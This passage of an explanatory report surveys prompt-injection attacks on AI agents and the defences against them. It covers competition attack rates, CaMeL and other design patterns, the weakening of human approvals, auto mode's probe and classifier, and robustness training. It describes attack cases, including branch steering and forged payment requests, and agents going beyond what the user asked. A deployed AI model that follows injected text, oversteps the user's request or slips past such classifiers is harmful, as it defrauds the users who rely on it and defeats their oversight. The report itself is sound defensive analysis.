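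The narrow confidence intervals make the ranking look more certain than it is. The intervals are valid only if the attempts are independent, but participants reused attacks that had worked and could put as much effort as they liked into any scenario. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

The mix of models also differed between the kinds of agent. The computer-use scenarios left out three models that couldn't process images. All three were open-weight models, which were generally less robust, so leaving them out probably lowered the average for computer use.

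### In what sense are the rates an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the injection. They knew exactly which tool call they had to cause and could see which tools the agent had already used. A dishonest supplier attacking a customer's invoice agent would normally have to find out or guess all of this.

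"Single-turn" means that the agent read the hostile text and acted once, although it could call several tools while doing so. The attacker couldn't follow up on what the agent did, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who corresponds with an invoice agent for a week.

Even for single turns, the rates aren't a strict bound. The concealment requirement excludes attacks that did harm but left a trace in the reply. Participants also saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, so any successful attack they didn't submit counts as a failure. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts.

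Better attackers would also have higher success rates. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% to 2.5%, and the rate against Qwen3 VL, an openly available model, was 53%. The 44 attacks in that set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 were especially effective, working between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models.

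The bound is best read as reflecting what the attackers knew. They knew more than most real attackers would, but most were not experts, and a real attacker may need to succeed only once.

### Does the same kind of agent always do worst?

Tool use had the highest attack success rate in the competition overall, but Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more vulnerable in computer use. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 1.1% of computer-use attempts and 0.6% of tool-use attempts, while the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 16.2% and 8.9%. Dziemian and colleagues name Opus 4.5 as the only exception, although their figures show both.

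Later tests rank the kinds of agent differently. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, which resisted every coding attack even when the attacker had 200 attempts. In computer use, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios.

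Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from attacks submitted in its competitions. The version in the Fable 5.1 card covers 37 scenarios and uses 1,804 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.8% against Opus 5, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most other models.

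| Test | Tool use | Computer use | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, 13 models, per attempt | **4.82%** | 3.13% | 2.51% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | | **17.8%** on the first attempt | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1, within 15 attempts | 0.0% | **4.1%** | 0.3% |
| Shade attacker, Fable 5.1, per attempt | | 0.07% | **9.26%** |

The rows use different measures, so only the order within each row is meaningful. Each kind of agent comes last in at least one row. Coding and computer use appear in opposite orders in the final two rows, although both rows are for the same model and come from the same system card.

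The fallback explains part of that reversal, because Opus 4.8 gave nearly all the answers in the Shade coding test. Chance may explain some of it too. For the benchmark, Anthropic counts five successful runs out of 7,124 with Fable 5.1, across all three kinds of agent. A ranking based on five events could easily change if Gray Swan ran the test again.

The models also change too quickly for the rankings to stay reliable. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that the computer-use weakness in Opus 4.6 had almost disappeared two months later in Claude Mythos Preview, against which single attacks succeeded 0.43% of the time. A company that rejected computer-use agents in February because of Opus 4.6's 17.8% failure rate would have relied on a figure that was soon out of date.

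### When the score changes and the model does not

Anthropic tested Opus 5 for that model's system card in July 2026 and again for the Fable 5.1 card in September. Some results were higher the second time and others were lower, even though the model was the same.

| Opus 5 without injection safeguards | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, share of attempts | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Browser use, share of attempts | 3.70% | 2.09% |
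| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |

The September coding test was the first to count answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which handled 57% of the requests to Opus 5 that got a valid response. Gray Swan also corrected the settings after finding that some runs labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning. The benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the browser test went from 129 environments to 110.

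Comparisons within one card are safer. In the July card, Anthropic put the success rate of browser attacks without safeguards at 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.70% for Opus 5 on the same test. With safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 environments. That result prompted The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September test, again no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on, but one succeeded against Fable 5 after it had fallen back to Opus 4.8.

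Comparisons between companies are harder still. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, while other companies' models ran as the public gets them, possibly with extra safeguards. This difference should favour the other companies, so it doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. Anthropic also leaves out models that participants had attacked in the competitions behind the benchmark, because many of those attacks were tailored to those models. OpenAI's 2.87% comes from its own environments and attacks, and can't be converted to the same scale.

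### What would isolate autonomy and write access?

None of these tests shows whether autonomy or write access makes an injection more likely to succeed. A coding test and a computer-use test differ in their tasks, input format (text or screenshots), attacks and often the mix of models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents may have had a lower attack success rate because the coding scenarios came from real transcripts and resembled the models' safety training. If so, the lower rate reflects that training rather than how coding agents are built.

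Autonomy and write access also barely vary in these tests. The model picks the steps in every kind of agent. In 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken a particular harmful action, so the agent had to be able to take it.

To include a read-only agent in a test of this sort, testers would have to record separately whether the model tried to follow the injected instruction and whether any harm resulted. Without a payment tool, the agent would score zero on fraudulent payments even if the model tried to make one. The protection would be real, but it would come from the missing tool rather than from the model resisting the injection.

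The closest comparisons hold more factors constant but do not vary write access. Korn gave different retrieval designs the same questions and poisoned documents, and Wang ran three loop designs on the same tasks.

A direct test could use four versions of the invoice program. Two would follow a fixed order of steps, and two would let the model choose the steps. In each pair, one version could only save a draft and the other could pay. All four would use the same model, invoices and injections. If attack results differed between the two versions that could pay, autonomy would be the likely cause.

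Such a test would need many runs because attacks now succeed so rarely. Testers would need about 1,100 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 4%. They would need more if attempts at the same invoice tend to succeed or fail together. At Fable 5.1's 0.1% rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, detecting a doubling would take over 20,000 runs of each version.

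Researchers would also have to decide whether the attacker may adapt to each version. Using identical injections keeps the attack constant, but an attack written for a free-running agent may ask for steps that a fixed pipeline doesn't have. Letting the attacker adapt is more realistic, but a difference in results could then come from the attacker's skill with one design. Running the test both ways would show how much of the fixed pipeline's advantage remains once the attacker knows how it works.

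## How far can redesign reduce exposure, and what does it cost?

Published tests don't yet show how much protection a fixed order of steps gives, but developers can often work out from a design the worst an injection could do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues took this approach in June 2025, proposing that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. Under this rule, an injection may still affect the model's output, but it can't cause the agent to make a payment or delete a file.

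The principle also covers what the agent writes, since a link in an answer can leak data and a misleading note can affect a later run. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that apply the principle, some more strictly than others, and each pattern makes some tasks impossible.

### Six patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the model turns a request into one or more predefined actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. Text in the order records can't influence the model, but a hostile user may still steer it to any action on the list, so every action has to be safe for every user. The chatbot can't explain an odd charge on an order, because it would have to read the order, and it can't handle requests that its developers didn't anticipate.

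In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model chooses its tool calls before it reads any of their results. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The model commits to two calls, one that reads today's calendar and one that emails the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient. But the model writes the email after reading the entry, so the attacker can still control what it says. The boss might get a false schedule, or what looks like the user's request to approve a payment.

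The recipient is safe only because the user named him. If the user had asked the assistant to write to the first meeting's organiser, the address would have come from the calendar, where an attacker could have planted it. A fixed list of harmless-looking tools can also be misused. An assistant that has committed only to finding and moving files could still find confidential ones and copy them to a public network drive. The pattern also rules out tasks where one result determines which tool the agent needs next.

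The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model call that has no tools and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Code or another model then combines the answers. If the task is to find this month's invoices among a set of files, each call reports only whether its file is an invoice. A hostile file might be wrongly counted as an invoice, as a fake invoice could be, but it can't change how the program treats the other files. This protection is lost if the model that sends the results to the accounts department also reads the files. The pattern doesn't suit questions that require reading documents together, such as whether a letter contradicts a contract.

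The dual LLM pattern is more general. It divides the work between a privileged model, which plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. An injection can therefore alter only the contents of the variables. But the privileged model can't adapt its plan to what a document says unless the quarantined model's answer is restricted to a few fixed values.

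In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a complete program before anything is read. In the schedule example, the program would read the calendar, have a second model format the entries and email the result to John Doe. A program can include conditions and loops, so it can handle more situations than a fixed list of steps, but only those the model foresaw. An injection in the calendar can still change the contents of the email.

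Context minimisation mainly defends against hostile users. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the application then removes the customer's words before a model writes the reply. The instruction can still distort the query, but it can't directly affect the reply. The drawback is that the reply can't take account of anything the query left out. A medical chatbot built this way would base its reply on a summary of the patient's symptoms and miss anything else the patient mentioned.

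The patterns restrict different features of an application:

| Pattern | Autonomy | Outside data | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | One choice from a list | No tool results reach the model | Listed actions only |
| Plan-then-execute | None over the choice of tools after planning | Not reduced | Tools in the plan only |
| Map-reduce | Little, since the developer sets the steps | Only restricted answers reach the acting model | None for the models that read documents |
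| Dual LLM | Planner can't choose steps from what documents say | Hidden from the planner | None for the reading model |
| Code-then-execute | None over the steps after the program is written | Hidden from the planner | None for the reading model |
| Context minimisation | Not reduced | User's words removed before the reply | Not reduced |

None of the patterns requires the application as a whole to give up write access. The schedule assistant can still send email, but it has to choose the recipient before it opens the calendar. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because no single one is likely to cover every threat. A supplier portal might use context minimisation against hostile users and map-reduce against hostile attachments.

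### How CaMeL works

Fixing the plan leaves the contents of each tool call open to attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a Google DeepMind system that addresses this.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a gap that CaMeL closes in the dual LLM pattern, which he had proposed two years earlier. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so an instruction planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to that address without seeing it.

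Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles this in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a program in a restricted version of the language Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address and sends the reminder.
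2. A custom interpreter runs the program. It labels the fetched email with its source and with the people who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the format of an email address. The interpreter gives this address the same labels as the email it came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels. One policy might allow email only to addresses the user already trusts.
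5. If the policy allows the call, the interpreter makes it. Otherwise, it blocks the call or asks the user.

This applies taint tracing to individual variables. An untrusted email taints only the values derived from it, unlike in the basic design of Costa and colleagues, so the program can still send a message whose recipient and text came from the user.

Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI. But someone has to write and update its policies, and he worries about any system that leaves this to ordinary users.

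The interpreter also has to track labels correctly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found cases where CaMeL's interpreter does not. When a condition depends on a secret, such as whether a bank balance exceeds a threshold, CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it as a result. If the program doesn't change the variable, CaMeL leaves it unmarked, even though the unchanged value also reveals whether the condition was met. They built an alternative system with machine-checked proofs that information can't leak in this way.

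### Task completion on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated applications. It has four environments (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 attack cases.

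Debenedetti and colleagues use ordinary code to check the state of the environment after each run, for example whether the right payment went out. They do not use a language model as the judge because an injection might hijack it too. They measure how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" this benchmark. Later tests by other researchers also found that it stops nearly all the attacks, but that it greatly reduces the number of tasks completed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of an adapted version on the full benchmark, and Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks three times each with two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5.

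| Test of CaMeL | Completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All environments (*SecureClaw*) | 29 of 97 tasks (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Banking, policy checks off (Garby and colleagues) | 66 of 96 runs (69%) | 5 of 622 |
| Banking, policy checks on (Garby and colleagues) | 36 of 96 runs (38%) | 0 of 588 |

In the second row, CaMeL still wrote its program before reading any data, so the row does not represent an undefended agent. The drop from 69% to 38% therefore comes from the policy checks and is only part of CaMeL's total loss in performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* puts the loss in task completion from CaMeL and similar defences at up to 30% compared with undefended agents.

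These percentages depend on the setup. The banking environment has only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are wide. CaMeL also requires the format of each tool's results in advance, because the model writes the program before it receives any results. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit these formats, so a developer who doesn't add them may get worse performance.

Fixing the program in advance stops most of the banking attacks without any policy. Garby and colleagues classified the attack in 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs as needing a tool call or file that the program for the user's task would never include. For example, an attacker can't make a payment if the program only summarises past transactions. The attacks in the other 47 pairs need only steps that the program might already contain, so stopping them depends on labels and policies.

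The first group had one exception. When a user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file exactly, the model wrote a program that was fixed in advance but could carry out any instructions the file contained. With the policy checks off, this allowed an attack to succeed once with each model.

In the same environment, strict policies block useful work. Three of the 16 banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, as an invoice program does. A policy that never allows untrusted text to influence a payment makes these tasks impossible. In the system that Garby and colleagues built, the planning model can mark a particular piece of untrusted data as acceptable before reading any such data. With its checks on, this system completed 75% of the banking runs using GPT-5.2.

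Across three models, attacks succeeded against it in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Labels can't distinguish a false request from a real one if both arrive through the same channel.

Completion rates also don't show how much human help an agent needs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* compares agents on the AgentDojo benchmark when nobody is available to approve their actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks. An agent that tracked labels and planned around its policies completed 59.1%, because it needed approval only when a policy check failed.

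### Several agents and checks before running

CaMeL was designed for one agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several CaMeL-protected agents and found that the protection could fail between them. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent collected job applicants' details, which contained an injection, from one agent and asked a second to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinating agent treated the details as data, but it put the summary inside its request to the second agent. That agent treated the whole request, including the injection, as its user's instructions and also emailed the details to an outsider.

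One remedy is to send instructions and data separately, with the labels attached to the data. An accounts department could use this method if one agent reads suppliers' emails and another makes payments. In tests with five models, on a version of AgentDojo that splits each environment's tools between several agents, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of test cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels.

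The 12.9% comes mostly from older models. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 but in none against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5, since the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model. On a separate set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall and 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. All these tests ran without security policies, so completion would probably drop further for a company that needed them.

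CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs, so the program may do a lot of work before it reaches a forbidden step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) added a check of the whole program before it starts. It maps the program's possible paths and tests them against rules about order, such as requiring approval before a certain action. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. The check could reject an invoice program that would pay before checking the purchase order, without letting it call any tool. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

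### Computer use

A computer-use agent normally looks at the screen before every click, whereas CaMeL requires the whole plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planning model write branches for the situations it expects. A separate model looks at the screen, reports what it sees and finds the buttons. If a cookie notice appears, for example, the program takes the branch that closes it.

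These programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for the AgentDojo programs. Roughly half of each program is fallbacks that any given run doesn't use.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the protected version completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. The paper's headline figure of 57% is relevant only if someone can tell which attempt worked and if retrying is harmless, which isn't true of a payment.

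The paper also reports a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, from 24.4% without protection to 29.0% with it, but the protected score counts the best of three attempts. With a single attempt, it would have been about 22%, slightly below the unprotected score.

The protected agent used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. With the same planning method, FIDES (Costa et al.) used 29.6 times as many because it calls the planning model again at every step.

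An attacker still can't add an action to the program, but may be able to choose among the branches already in it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Having a second model check the screen raised token use to about 6.6 times that of an unprotected agent but didn't reliably stop such attacks. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the same tool call, a click, might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

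### Do agents have to choose their steps from what they read?

The main objection to these designs is that people want agents for tasks nobody can plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan can therefore score well on AgentDojo, even if it would make the agent useless for tasks that require replanning.

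Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that require replanning, in shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each task also includes a legitimate instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail. In their tests, agents using CaMeL or other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent.

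AgentDyn contains only tasks of this kind, so it can't show how common they are in real work. Foerster and colleagues argue that many computer tasks need less improvisation than they seem to, because the same few situations keep coming up. Their results only partly support this, because the protected agent failed most of Claude's tasks on the first attempt.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept much of the objection. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to be reliably secure, and advise developers to build agents for specific applications instead. In their view, an email and calendar assistant rarely needs to choose its sequence of actions from untrusted text, so it would lose little by planning those actions before reading any. They are less optimistic about coding assistants. In their safest design, the assistant receives only a strictly formatted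 list of a software library's functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters, so it loses the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on.

The developer can narrow the invoice job in a similar way, even if the agent has to handle whatever suppliers write about. A quarantined model could sort emails into five categories, such as new invoices, complaints and changes of address, and the developer could write a fixed procedure for each category. A hostile email could then trigger the wrong procedure but couldn't create a new one. Every procedure would have to be safe for any supplier to start, and a clerk would handle emails that fit no category.

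OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* similarly advises developers to design workflows so that "untrusted data never directly drives agent behavior", and to extract only specific fields from outside text, such as a choice from a fixed list. It also warns against putting untrusted text in developer messages, which take priority over user messages. OpenAI now lists the undated guide, which recommends GPT-5, under "Legacy APIs", but this advice doesn't depend on the model.

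OpenAI adds that structured fields and isolation greatly reduce the risk but do not remove it. In the invoice program, a free-text field for the supplier's comments could still contain an injected instruction, so the developer has to keep its contents away from any model that can make payments or send messages.

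## Can approvals, filters and more robust models stand in for narrower access?

Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools makes an agent less useful, especially for open-ended jobs. A company could instead let its invoice agent read all correspondence, write to anyone and pay any account, with four safeguards. Training can teach the model to ignore instructions in the text it reads. A probe can inspect each email before the model acts on it. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "allow" and "block", can check each action before it runs. A person can approve the most sensitive actions.

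Supporters of this approach can point to how hard recent models are to hijack. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Willison also describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his test assistant, which ran on the older Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.05%. The attempts probably weren't independent, and Willison warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

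### What people approve

Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. However, users rejected 39% of Claude's plans. They may review an occasional plan for the whole job more carefully than frequent requests to approve single commands, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

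Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting real files.

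Attention seems to fade in real projects too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code from AI agents. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same repositories over the same period, so the change can't be explained by reviewers becoming more lenient in general. They may have had good reasons to trust the agents more, but the drop in comments suggests that they also inspected the code less.

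Even an attentive person may not be able to tell what approving a request would do. For example, a command that runs a script can look routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

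Better approval requests might help. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some altogether. It also hypothesizes, for later studies to test, that people decide better when a request previews the action's effects and review less closely as requests accumulate. With the invoice agent, the clerk would learn much more from "pay $4,800 to an account not on file" than from "run payment 4417".

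According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. Interrupting can catch a visible mistake, but it is less useful against a concealed injection because few people read the full record of tool calls.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most of these approvals with software. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic extended it to most of its Claude apps from late October. One layer checks what the agent reads and another checks what it does:

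1. When a tool returns a result, a probe scans it for signs of an injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning that tells the agent to distrust the content and return to the user's request. The agent still reads the content.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules allow low-risk ones, such as reading a file or editing files inside the project.
3. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Its first stage is fast and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully.
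4. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands control back to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that hostile text in them can't influence the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's explanations, because a hijacked agent might generate persuasive arguments for a harmful action.

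Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay the month's bills, and the agent calls the payment tool with an account number. A classifier like auto mode's can't determine whether the number came from the company's records or from a forged attachment, whereas CaMeL's labels record that source. Anthropic acknowledges the classifier's general limitation and accepts it in exchange for resistance to injection. Such a classifier should therefore be better at catching an action that doesn't belong to the task than at catching a false detail in one that does.

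Anthropic published these error rates in its engineering post:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions allowed, of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts needless blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls, but roughly triples the share of leaks that get through. The 17% in the middle row is about nine of 52 cases in which the agent went beyond the user's request without an injection. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

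In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which automated permission systems also missed some overreaching actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. An instruction such as "deal with this month's invoices" is similarly unclear about which actions the user has approved.

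Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking it with synthetic cases, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of Apollo's attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. That result is based partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

### Training models to ignore injected instructions

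In robustness training, developers collect injections that work, then train the model to finish the user's task without following them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for injections against the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users.

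In the same post, from December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. OpenAI was more optimistic about training in later posts but didn't withdraw that statement. In March 2026, it reported that most of the attacks it knew of against ChatGPT failed because of the model's training. It expected that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person, but added that such a model may not be feasible or affordable for every application.

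The strongest evidence that training helps came in July. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained alongside a group of defending models, so each side had to improve as the other did. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Its general abilities didn't suffer, and the improvement didn't come from refusing legitimate requests.

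GPT-5.6 Sol fails on an average of 0.05% of direct injections, but some cases are harder. For one class of attack, OpenAI says only that the success rate is now below 10%, down from more than 95% against GPT-5.1. The average also measures resistance to GPT-Red, the same attacker used in the model's training.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more robust. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools by training copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the attacks each had found. The first tool had succeeded on 69% of the practice tasks and the second on 33%. Yet the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks hijacked the model trained on the first tool's attacks in 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other model.

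Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, gives the numbers behind these percentages. The first tool supplied 7,132 training attacks and the second 4,282. The test had only 40 tasks, and the gap of 19 hijacked tasks to 11 could be due to chance. However, the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups He and colleagues tried. Zorz's summary that more attacks left agents "easier to hijack" compares the two trained models with each other. Both were probably more robust than the original model, because the researchers chose the 40 tasks for the fact that simple attacks already worked on all of them without training.

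He et al. attribute the result partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a strategy that works, it tends to reword that strategy, so a model trained on thousands of successful attacks may learn to resist only a few kinds. Their system rewards the attacker for finding new strategies. When attackers could adapt over many attempts, between 0% and 10% of attacks succeeded against models trained this way. Qwen3-4B also completed 65% of ordinary tasks after this training, up from 62% before. Task completion matters because a model can learn to resist attacks by stopping work whenever its data looks suspicious, which also leaves the user's task unfinished.

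### Do low rates hold against new attacks?

Critics of guarded access doubt that measured rates predict what a determined attacker will achieve. Meta bases its Rule of Two on the premise that prompt injection is a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all LLMs. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar view from Ariel Fogel in June 2026. Willison calls the 95% block rate that filter vendors advertise "very much a failing grade" in web security, because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that many published defences failed against attacks adapted to them.

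OpenAI's own results show that a model can look far safer in tests where only people attack it. In a copy of the Gray Swan competition, human attackers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84%.

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, one of its employees, Thariq Shihipar, joked that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that software was a better safeguard than asking people to approve every few steps. But he noted that auto mode had missed 11% of dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wanted more independent confirmation of its resistance to injection. He doubted that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like an ordinary part of the job.

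Trajectory Labs' result of no successes in 720 attempts shows very little about what auto mode added. According to Anthropic, attacks on the same generation of Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with auto mode off and no other safeguards. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average. The result is still evidence that the models resisted these particular attacks.

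Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison later accepted a reader's correction that this wasn't classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. The case therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs figure, but it shows that an attacker can sometimes get harmful code past both layers without relying on the weakness the probe checks for.

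### Do the layers fail independently?

If a probe misses 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 5%, only 0.5% get past both, provided that their failures are independent. If the classifier's failures all fall among the attacks that the probe also misses, 5% get through, ten times as many. (These percentages are hypothetical, and they assume that the agent always heeds the probe's warning.)

Anthropic argues that the two layers "compound". An injection has to get past the probe and then lead the agent to an action that the classifier classifies as safe and in line with the user's request. Since the classifier never receives the hostile text, wording that gets past the probe can't affect the classifier in the same way. This is a good reason to expect the layers to fail somewhat independently, but Anthropic's post doesn't report how often both fail together.

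Both could fail for the same reason, though. OpenAI says filters usually miss forged emails that read like normal correspondence, and the payment such an email requests may also look like normal work to a classifier.

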